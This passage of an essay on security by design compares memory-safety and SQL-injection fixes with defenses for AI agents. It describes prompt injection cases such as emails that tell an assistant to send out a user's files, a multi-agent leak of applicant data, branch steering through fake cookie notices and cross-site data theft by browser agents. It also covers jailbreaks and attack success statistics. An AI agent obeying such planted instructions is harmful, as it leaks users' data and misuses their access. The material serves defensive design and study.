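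Full memory safety, which prevents a program from ever using memory it shouldn't, would stop all such attacks, but in 2013 it looked impractical. One tool that added complete bounds checks to existing C programs slowed them by 67% on average, and Szekeres and colleagues found that vendors rarely adopted anything that slowed programs by more than about 10%. They also thought it unrealistic to rewrite everything in safer languages, because billions of lines of C and C++ already existed.

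### Android's move to Rust

Memory-safe languages have the protection built in. In Rust, a list stores its length, and a program that tries to read an item past the end gets an error instead of unrelated data. The compiler also rejects ordinary Rust code that might use memory after freeing it. Java and Go prevent that mistake by freeing memory automatically, only once nothing refers to it. The extra checks often slow programs only slightly, because compilers can remove the ones they can prove unnecessary.

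Google reduced memory errors in Android, its phone operating system, without rewriting most of the old C and C++ code. Around 2019, Android's developers began moving new work to memory-safe languages. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common.

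Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is very imprecise because it comes from a single flaw in about 5 million lines. People have also had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. Even with ten times as many flaws, its vulnerability rate would be about 500 times lower than that of the C and C++ code.

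That one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, an image library, and Google fixed it before any public release. Memory errors are still possible because about 4% of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows risky operations it normally forbids. One of the older kinds of defense would have prevented anyone from exploiting the flaw on most devices. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with off-limits areas, so the overflow caused a crash.

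Google's explanation for the fast decline is that vulnerabilities are concentrated in new or recently changed code. As code gets older, people find and fix its flaws. If a vulnerability survives for λ years on average, the density of vulnerabilities after *t* years is

e^(−*t*/λ)

times the original density. With λ = 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about one-seventh, of the density of new code. A large study of open-source software implies a slower decline, to just under a third. In the simulation, memory errors become rarer even while the total amount of unsafe code grows, because most of it is old.

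Old code is still a source of vulnerabilities, though. Most of Android's code was memory-unsafe in 2024, and Google was still adding C++ in 2025. By then, no memory vulnerability in Rust code had reached a public Android release, so Android's remaining memory vulnerabilities must come almost entirely from C and C++. Google's estimates also predate the recent surge in vulnerabilities found with AI, so old code may contain more flaws than they suggest. The move to memory-safe languages is less advanced elsewhere. More than half of critical open-source projects use memory-unsafe languages, according to FBI and CISA figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive.

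Rust also saved Google time. Its engineers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust code. Such savings give busy teams a good reason to keep using a safer language.

### What it takes to remove a class

Engineers first need a precise rule about what must never happen. "Build queries safely" is too vague for a compiler to check, so Google replaced it with a stricter rule that queries may contain only text from trusted sources. This forbids some harmless ways of building a query, but programmers can nearly always write the same query with placeholders.

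They also need a mechanism that enforces the rule for every possible input, because a tester can try a million inputs and miss the one that matters. A database that keeps commands and values apart enforces the rule even for inputs nobody has tested.

Finally, the safe way has to be the default, and developers must not be able to bypass it easily. At Google, a programmer who wants to use a risky operation needs approval from a team of experts. Kern admits that a determined programmer could still sneak untrusted text into a TrustedSqlString, but the system is meant to protect well-meaning people from their own mistakes.

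The MOVEit attacks illustrate why defaults matter. By 2004 the industry had a precise rule and a working mechanism for preventing SQL injection, but many companies left it to each programmer to use them.

### The case for designing safety into AI

Williams-King and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, argue that AI labs are repeating the history of memory errors. Labs first train a model on enormous amounts of text and only then train it to refuse harmful requests. They compare this to adding security to the internet after it was built. A model can respond to far more inputs than any set of safety examples can cover, so safety training leaves gaps. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-4o refused a request in two languages but answered a variation that its safety training had probably missed.

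The paper also argues that a model's inputs are its commands, just as an overflow can turn data into instructions. For 22 months, until July 2024, anyone could override the system prompts on OpenAI's leading models with one short phrase. Finding a new attack took so little effort that bloggers kept lists of working jailbreaks, while defenses took much more work and often failed against slightly different attacks. The paper predicts that attackers will keep winning until labs adopt more principled designs.

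One such design would require an AI to supply a mathematical proof that a proposed action is harmless. A simple program could check the proof without anyone having to understand how the AI produced it. Another design, which Bengio has worked on, would estimate an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm and allow the action only if that limit is low enough.

The prediction about attackers now looks too pessimistic in one respect. The tests by UK AISI and FAR.AI suggest that some labs have made jailbreaks much harder to find without the redesign that Williams-King and colleagues wanted. But safety training and classifiers are more like stack canaries than like Rust, because they make a successful attack less likely without ruling it out.

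### Which conditions a language model meets

A lab that wants to prevent jailbreaks by design, as Google did with SQL injection, might start with a rule that its model must never help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

| Condition | SQL injection | Memory errors | Helping with cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A precise rule | Commands contain only trusted text | Programs use only memory that belongs to them | No: the same request can be innocent or harmful |
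| A mechanism that covers every input | Yes: the database and the compiler | Yes: the compiler and checks while the program runs | No: training and classifiers only change the odds |
| A default that is hard to bypass | At Google, but not everywhere | Yes in Rust, outside "unsafe" blocks | Yes for models the lab hosts, no for open-weight models |

The lack of a precise rule is also a problem for the proof-based design. If someone asks a model to find the flaws in a mail server, a proof that the answer is harmless would have to account for who is asking and how they plan to use it. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that human intentions are hard to express mathematically. Estimating the probability of harm avoids the need for certainty, but the estimate is only as good as the AI's understanding of what counts as harm and how people behave.

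A lab could, as Google did, adopt a stricter rule that is easier to check. It could forbid its model to discuss computer security at all, but someone would still have to decide which programming questions count as security questions. The ban would also be a much greater burden than the SQL rule, because defenders would lose a useful tool and have no equivalent of a placeholder to use instead.

Prompt injection comes closer to meeting the conditions. A developer can state fairly precisely that a stranger's email must never cause an assistant to send a file. This is hard to enforce inside the model, which, as David C points out, only ever predicts the next token. Developers can label each piece of text with its source, much as Google does with TrustedSqlString, but the model may still follow an instruction in text labeled as untrusted. In Google's system, the compiler rejects any database call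 that passes the wrong type. Developers can still use compilers and permissions to enforce some rules in the ordinary software around the model.

Labs also can't copy Android's gradual switch to safer code. Google could write new parts of Android in Rust and leave the old parts alone while their flaws became rarer. A language model has no separate old and new parts, so each new model may have new flaws, even if the lab fixed most of the known flaws in the last one.

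### Attacks nobody has thought of yet

A skeptic could object that designers can only rule out attacks they already understand. Google similarly writes in its book on secure systems that no framework can prevent everything, and that attackers may still discover a new kind of attack. Before 1998, few programmers would have thought to keep customers' text out of database commands. Rust doesn't prevent SQL injection or stop a programmer from forgetting to check whether a user has permission to open a file. Missing permission checks rose from ninth to fourth in MITRE's 2025 ranking.

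Attackers can still discover new classes of flaw, but new tricks help them much less within a class that engineers have removed. A bounds check stops a program from writing past the end of a list, whatever trick the attacker uses. Google didn't have to predict those tricks, because its rule limits what the program can do with memory. When someone discovers a new class, Google's engineers can often fix it once in a shared framework instead of separately in hundreds of applications.

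AI labs have part of this advantage because they can update a hosted model's safeguards for every user at once. But unless a lab's rules are precise and it has a way to enforce them, it still has to anticipate new tricks for breaking them. Anthropic had to redesign its classifiers after its researchers found new ways to extract the same forbidden information.

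## Designing systems that limit prompt injection

David C argues that a language model only predicts the next token, so it has nothing like the separation between commands and values that makes parameterized queries work. Developers try to add a separation by training the model to favor the user's words or by putting markers around third-party text, but the underlying technology doesn't make that distinction. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

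David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For example, an email assistant that follows a stranger's instructions lets the stranger use its access to the user's mail. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. But he calls language models "inherently confusable" because he doubts that anyone can fully fix them.

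He therefore advises developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the assistant has, and to limit those tools with ordinary code. Developers should also log failed tool calls, since attackers will probably need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

This argument is convincing about the model itself, but ordinary software around the model can do what the database does for SQL by controlling which text the model reads and what is allowed to happen afterward. David C agrees and points to one of the first major designs of this kind, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

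### How CaMeL works

Those researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, named their system CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), in which Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but never receives text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

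Suppose a user tells an email assistant, "Bob emailed me to ask for a file. Please send it to the address in his message." Bob's message includes a forwarded newsletter in which a stranger has hidden an instruction to send the stranger all of the user's files. An ordinary assistant can use its sending tool while it reads the message, so it may follow that instruction.

In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request. It turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language:

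```
message = latest_email(sender = "Bob")
title   = ask_quarantined_model("Which file does Bob want?", message)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should it go?", message)
file    = find_file(title)
send_email(to = address, attachment = file)
```

No line of this program sends all of the user's files. The instruction hidden in Bob's message can't add one, because the model that writes the program never reads the message.

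An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When it reaches the second and third lines, it passes the message to the quarantined model. This model is as easy to fool as any other, but it can only return an answer, so the worst it can do is return a wrong one, such as the stranger's address instead of Bob's.

The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter labels it untrusted. If the program later uses the address to compute another value, the interpreter labels that value untrusted too.

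Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might always let the assistant open the latest email, but let it send mail only to people the user already trusts. The injected order was to leak every file. Because the stranger isn't someone the user trusts, the interpreter stops and asks the user whether to send one file to an unfamiliar address.

CaMeL adds the labels and the policy to Willison's proposal. With the two models alone, the file would have gone to the stranger, because nothing checked the address that the quarantined model returned. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding this flaw, which he had missed.

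CaMeL's labels do for an assistant what Google's TrustedSqlString does for a database, because the interpreter can refuse to run a line.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit. Pulling an address out of an email is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that hosts the privileged model would then never see the user's mail.

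### Security and cost in later tests

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five language models on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They planted malicious instructions in the data the assistants would read. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks. Several agents shared the work, and each ran CaMeL separately.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
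| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Out of 4,745 attacks in total, about 610 succeeded without CaMeL and about nine with it. (Flash Lite's low rate is probably no credit to its security. It completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks either.)

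CaMeL also lowered the models' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most of this loss probably comes from having to plan before seeing the data. An ordinary assistant can open a file, find a table where it expected a letter, and adjust. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the code that handles the file before the file is opened. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what every tool returns, because otherwise the model couldn't write a program to use the results.

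The test also ran CaMeL without policies, since the results would otherwise have depended on the choice of policies. In everyday use, policies would block some harmless actions and interrupt the user with questions, so the real loss of usefulness could be larger. But policies would also stop attacks that the test left out, such as the swapped address.

CaMeL did worse in a test by the developers of a competing system, SecureClaw. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an obvious interest in the result. Still, both tests found very few successful attacks and a substantial loss of useful work.

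CaMeL also needs more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a filter as an alternative, found that CaMeL read 2.82 times as many tokens as an undefended assistant on a typical task and wrote 2.73 times as many. The filter wrote nearly as many but read only about half as many as the undefended assistant. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes another competing defense, found CaMeL much slower than light filters because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary tool call.

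Whether these trade-offs are worthwhile depends on what the assistant can do. A company whose assistant can move money might reasonably accept slower work and some failed tasks. Someone who wants an assistant to summarize newsletters would gain little protection in return, especially if the assistant has no tools that could do harm.

Taken alone, these results also make the case for CaMeL look weaker for the newest models, but they come from a fixed set of attacks that didn't adapt to the model. GPT-5.5 blocked every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed, with no measurable gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general immunity, because adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model covered.

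### What an attacker can still change

CaMeL protects the list of actions much better than the text those actions handle. If a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, a stranger's message can make the summary false, and no policy on sending mail will detect the error. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that emails the user's schedule to a boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the boss receives, although it can't make the assistant write to anyone else.

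Some requests also leave the choice of actions to an outsider. If the user says "do whatever this form asks", the steps are in the form, and the privileged model can't plan them because it can't read the form. CaMeL must either fail at such tasks or let untrusted text choose the actions, which it was designed to prevent.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about ordinary users doing this, since he still hasn't mastered the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service. If the policies are too strict, the assistant keeps asking for approval, and people get into the habit of clicking yes. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a fraudulent email in 2025 while jet-lagged.

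CaMeL's labels also have a subtler gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) describes a program that changes a value only if some secret condition is true. If the condition is false, the program skips the change, and CaMeL never labels the value as depending on the secret. But anyone who sees that the value hasn't changed can infer that the condition was false. One such yes-or-no answer is usually harmless, and many security systems tolerate leaks of that size, but a long enough series of them could reveal a password.

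*CaMeLoT* (2026) addresses a different weakness of CaMeL, which checks its policies while the program runs and so can reach a forbidden step halfway through a task. CaMeLoT adds formal logic for checking the program before it starts. If that works well, the user could learn of a problem before the assistant has sent the first of three emails.

### Assistants that delegate

Companies increasingly build systems in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialized ones. The nine or so attacks that got past CaMeL in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues all exploited the fact that each specialized agent treats whatever the coordinator sends it as a request from its user.

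In one demonstration, the researchers asked a coordinator agent to send a colleague named Julie a summary of some job applications. The coordinator got the applications from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. CaMeL kept it away from the privileged models of the coordinator and the database agent. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent wrote to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

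Every agent had followed CaMeL's rules, so this was the kind of failure that Hernan and colleagues had warned about. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that it is hard to avoid when one agent hands work to others. Under mild assumptions, if there are at least two agents and any tool returns untrusted data, at least one user request lets that data change an agent's plan.

The fix, multi-CaMeL, separates each request into an instruction and any values that came from a tool. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. This works like a parameterized query, with an instruction such as "send the attached content to the recipient" in place of the command and its question-mark placeholder.

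No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the tests. On the professional tasks, it lowered scores by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than CaMeL did, and by less than one point more for the two strongest models. A developer who has already accepted CaMeL's drawbacks therefore has little reason not to use multi-CaMeL.

### Assistants that use a screen

CaMeL depends on tools with clear meanings. A policy can restrict who receives an email because the sending tool has a field for the recipient. But many newer agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and clicking. A click at a given position might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is there.

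Planning is harder too, since the privileged model can't look at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had it write a plan for everything that might plausibly appear. The plan has branches for cases such as closing a cookie notice if there is one, or opening the browser if it isn't open. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

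A typical plan for using a screen has about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and 4 branches for a typical CaMeL plan for simulated office tasks. About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that the agent doesn't need on a given run. With this method, leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance on a standard test of computer use. Some small open-source models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a detailed plan helped them more than the lack of feedback hurt them.

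An attacker still can't add steps to such a plan, but may be able to choose which of its existing steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. The researchers considered comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but they also devised attacks that exploit the limits of each defense.

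Losing 43% or more of a leading model's performance is probably too much for a commercial product. The result is still encouraging, because it wasn't obvious that an agent whose planner never sees the screen could operate it at all.

FIDES, another system based on two models, does not write the whole plan in advance. According to Foerster and colleagues, it gets one action at a time from the privileged model and hides the contents of tool outputs. It has the same trouble with tasks whose steps are in the untrusted data.

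### Simpler designs for narrower assistants

Many products don't need a general assistant, and a developer who knows what the product is for can often isolate its agent more easily. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that apply, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
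| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the data, since the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data | Change details, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no | Get the malicious document misjudged |
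| Dual model | A model with tools plans, and a model without tools reads | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change any values that the policies don't check |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action that the message set off |

An assistant that has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department could use map-reduce, in which a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can make the model label that file an invoice, but they can't make the assistant send the other files to a stranger. The attacker gains almost nothing, because anyone who can plant a file could have planted a fake invoice instead.

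The recruiter with the stack of CVs could use the same design, with a separate copy of the model scoring each candidate. Hidden text in one CV couldn't lower a rival's score or make the assistant send out the other applications, but it could still raise its own candidate's score. Isolation works poorly when, as here, the attacker's goal is to change the value the model returns. The recruiter would need another safeguard, such as reading the top candidates' CVs before inviting them.

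David C quotes an even simpler rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something, its privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote it. A stranger who emails the user can't search the user's files or send mail as the user, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

This rule is easy to explain, and a developer can apply it without building a special interpreter, for instance by switching tools off once the assistant opens outside mail. But it can also block what the user asked for, since the assistant could no longer look for the file Bob wants after reading his message. CaMeL lets developers apply the rule more selectively, because only the quarantined model reads the message and has to give up its tools.

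Developers could also have the system ask the user to approve every important action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this suits an email assistant fairly well, since people expect to review a message before it's sent in their name. Approval works less well by voice, and even an attentive user may miss information that an attacker has hidden in an outgoing message.

### Training models to resist

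Labs have put much of their effort into training the model itself to ignore planted instructions and adding filters that look for them. Users give up much less with this approach than with CaMeL, because the assistant keeps all its tools and can still adapt to what it finds.

It also provides no guarantee. Willison says that 99% is "a failing grade" in application security, since attackers will look for the remaining 1%. As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, and an attacker can also send the same message to many people at once. If an injection works on one assistant in a thousand, someone who sends it to a million users will hijack about a thousand assistants.

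David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because people can reword an attack in endless ways. Nasr and colleagues tested published defenses in 2025 against attackers who adapted to them, and most of the defenses failed. Foerster and colleagues cite that work when they describe defenses based on recognizing patterns as fragile.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may contain many repeats of the same one, so a lab that counts only the total can overestimate how much its model has learned. Labs would do better to count how many different kinds of attack their testers find.

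Even so, training has made models much more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures, and VentureBeat and The Decoder report the following results for its Claude Opus models in 2026.

| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
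| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding but was quite easy to hijack when it operated a screen. A company that quoted only the coding figure would badly mislead its customers.

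Prompt injection also probably succeeds quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts, but in about a fifth of cases, 200 attempts weren't enough. A lab could learn a lot by finding out how these scenarios differ.

Opus 5's result in the browser is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that attacks almost never work. By the same arithmetic as for clean fuzzing runs, a true success rate of 2% would still result in no successful attacks about 7% of the time. The rate could also be higher for attacks unlike those in the test.

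Anthropic tests its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, against an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. The company reports significant progress since the first version. This test is tougher than a fixed list of attacks, but it still draws on techniques Anthropic already knows.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four outside research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test based on realistic office work, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from alarming results, but a single working attack is enough to show that a model is not immune.

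Browser agents can also undo older security protections. Since 1995 browsers have followed the same-origin policy, which keeps one website from reading data that belongs to another. A shopping site open in one tab can't read the user's bank balance in the next, but an agent that works across tabs can see both. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. In four, instructions planted on one page could get the agent to read data from another site.

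This is a clear example of a confused deputy. The browser still enforces the old rule against the shopping site, but the site can now include instructions for the agent to read the bank page on its behalf. Better training would make the agent less likely to follow them. A browser maker could also apply the rule about privileges by blocking the agent from opening the bank page while it is working on the shopping site. That block would hold even if the agent were fooled.

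Developers can combine isolation with trained resistance. Isolation limits what a hijacked model can do, but can't stop it from returning a false summary or a flattering score. Training the model to resist injection makes those outputs less likely. A sensible developer would start by isolating actions that the user can't undo, such as payments and outgoing mail, and rely on training for the rest.

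### Why isolation does little for jailbreaks

CaMeL protects the user's plan from third parties, but not from the user. Suppose a school builds its AI tutor on CaMeL, and a student jailbreaks it to get a graded essay. Because the student is the user, the student's words go straight to the privileged model, and there is no third-party text to quarantine. The interpreter detects no violation at any step, since the finished essay goes only to the student, who is allowed to read it.

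The school could configure CaMeL to treat the student's words as untrusted too, but then the privileged model would have no instructions left to follow.

Isolation also works by restricting the model's access to tools. This limits prompt injection because an injected instruction usually can't do damage unless the model uses a tool. It helps less against jailbreaks, where the model's answer may be enough to cause harm. If someone gets a model to write code for attacking a hospital, the lab can keep the model from connecting to the hospital's computers, but the user can copy the code and run it elsewhere.

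In a conversation with the analyst Kate Holterhoff for RedMonk, Willison said that people often mistake moderation for security. Moderation means keeping a model from saying bad things, while security means keeping an attacker from using it to leak private data or misuse its tools. A product can be good at one and bad at the other.

Isolation helps against jailbreaks when a product has a narrow purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture shop's chatbot, whose owner worries that customers will get it to say something embarrassing and share a screenshot. If the chatbot can only choose from a list of approved actions, such as linking to an order or opening the password settings, customers can't make it do anything else, however they word their messages. For a chatbot that quotes prices, the system can turn the customer's question into a database search and delete the question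 before the model writes its reply, which removes any demand for an absurd discount before it can affect the answer.

A general assistant can't use these designs without losing most of its value. People use Claude or GPT because they can ask for things that nobody listed in advance, and the same freedom lets a jailbreaker ask for something harmful.

A user may also copy text from a website into a request without noticing that it contains an attacker's instructions. This is prompt injection, since the user is the victim, but CaMeL treats everything in the request as trusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect against this attack. A developer could reduce the risk by giving users a separate place to paste outside material, which the system would send to the quarantined model.

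A model can get better at resisting prompt injection without getting better at refusing malicious requests from users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the report, though the card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some cases. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests from users least often.

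## Bug bounties for software and for AI models

Isolation does little against jailbreaks, so a lab has to find them before people who want to misuse its models do. Software companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities. AI labs have adopted bounties for some kinds of flaw and rejected them for others. Bounties do uncover flaws, but they make a product safer in the long run only if fewer flaws remain to be found, and the supply of jailbreaks may be endless.

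### From Netscape to Microsoft

Netscape started the practice in October 1995, when it offered cash and merchandise for flaws in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Few companies followed at first. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for each serious flaw in 2004. Google started a program for its Chrome browser in January 2010 and extended it to its websites that November.

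Microsoft didn't start paying for reports of flaws until 2013. Researchers were already sending it flaws without pay, usually in return for credit in the security bulletin, and in 2010 the company still said that paying for each flaw wasn't the best way to support them. Moussouris, who worked on Microsoft's relations with outside researchers, changed her managers' minds with evidence from the company's records. More and more reports were arriving through brokers, companies that buy flaws from the people who find them. Researchers were also holding back flaws in Internet Explorer until the finished version came out, when Microsoft's customers were already exposed to them. Brokers weren't buying flaws in test versions, so Microsoft could buy those early and fairly cheaply.

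Microsoft's first programs, announced in June 2013, followed this reasoning. For 30 days, the company paid up to $11,000 for a flaw in the preview of Internet Explorer 11. It also offered up to $100,000 for a new technique that defeated Windows defenses such as address randomization, because one such technique can make many flaws exploitable. James Forshaw won the first $100,000 award that October. He later wrote that Windows bugs had become harder to find.

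AI labs offer their largest jailbreak rewards for universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic has paid people to attack safeguards it hadn't released yet.

### How a program works

The rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 for its main public bounty, for example, begin with the scope, meaning which products and kinds of flaw qualify. The program covers the company's infrastructure and code but excludes attacks that flood a service with traffic, attempts to deceive employees, and anything related to the models' output, including jailbreaks.

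The rules also offer safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test the company's systems in good faith. Breaking into someone else's computers can be a crime, so few careful researchers would take part without this promise. In return, researchers must exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists and avoid looking at other people's data. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that jailbreakers may lack this protection, because asking a model for harmful material violates the labs' terms of use and many safe harbor promises cover only ordinary security flaws.

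When a report arrives, the company's engineers try to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is, a process called triage. Companies do a lot of triage for each real flaw they find. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), most reports to Google don't lead to a bug that a product team needs to fix.

If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first whose report it can reproduce. It pays one bounty for several flaws with the same cause. For example, Anthropic is reworking how Claude Code, its programming assistant, asks for permission before running commands. It still accepts reports of ways around the current system, but will probably close them as duplicates if the new design fixes them. An advocate of secure design would approve, since the company is removing the cause instead of paying for each instance.

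Duplicate reports are harder to identify for jailbreaks than for software flaws. Engineers can trace two software flaws to the same line of code, but they have nothing so definite to compare in two differently worded jailbreaks. A lab could count two jailbreaks as one if the same fix stops both, but it would have to build the fix first. A lab that defines duplicates too narrowly will pay repeatedly for rewordings, but if the definition is too broad, someone with a new technique will get nothing and may not submit again.

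The size of a bounty usually depends on how important the target is and how much damage the flaw could do. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, and its reviewers adjust each payment for factors such as the quality of the report and whether the attack works only under unusual conditions.

### Whether money brings in better reports

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid 501 bounties, worth about $580,000, and Mozilla paid 190, worth about $570,000. The rewarded flaws made up 28% of the vulnerabilities listed in Chrome's security advisories over that period and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each program cost about as much as employing one security engineer, who would be very unlikely to find that many flaws alone.

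Google received reports of more than twice as many flaws as Mozilla for almost the same money. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google usually paid much less and saved its large rewards for exceptional finds. The chance of a big reward may have attracted people, but the two browsers differ in too many other ways to be sure. The comparison with a salary also makes both programs look like somewhat better value than they were, because it leaves out the cost of the engineers who handle the reports, and because some finders would have reported flaws for free.

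Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, had a better way to test the effect of reward size. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most important services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. The researchers compared the 18 months before the change with the six months starting in July, using 957 distinct flaws from 487 people. They checked the results against two other Google programs whose rewards had stayed the same.

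The total number of flaws reported rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but the researchers couldn't clearly attribute this to the money. The evidence of an effect is better for the most valuable reports. Google learned of three more flaws a month in its most important services, and the number jumped at the time of the change. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The two comparison programs had no significant increase in either measure.

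Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. The average reward for an exceptional report rose by 157% and the number of such reports by 211%, so the elasticity was about 1.3. For flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the average reward rose by 230% and the number of flaws by 55%, so the elasticity was only about 0.24.

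Google's monthly spending on these severe flaws, calculated by multiplying the averages, rose from about $23,000 to about $116,000, and it received reports of five or six more of them a month. Each additional flaw therefore cost about $17,000. That is still cheap if a criminal would otherwise have found it, but most of the extra money went on flaws that researchers would probably have reported anyway.

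The higher rewards attracted a few very productive newcomers, though not more newcomers overall, and existing participants found more of the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across a flaw while using Google's products and need only enough money to make writing it up worthwhile. A small group hunts for flaws professionally and goes where the pay is good. Some of Google's productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programs, in which case those programs lost part of what Google gained.

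### Do the flaws run out?

These studies count the flaws people found, not the ones left for attackers to exploit. Fixing 100 flaws makes a product much safer if it had 200, but barely safer if it had a million.

Suppose a product gains *a* new flaws a year as its developers add code, and people find and fix a fraction *r* of the existing flaws each year. The total settles at the level where gains equal losses, which is

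*a*/*r*

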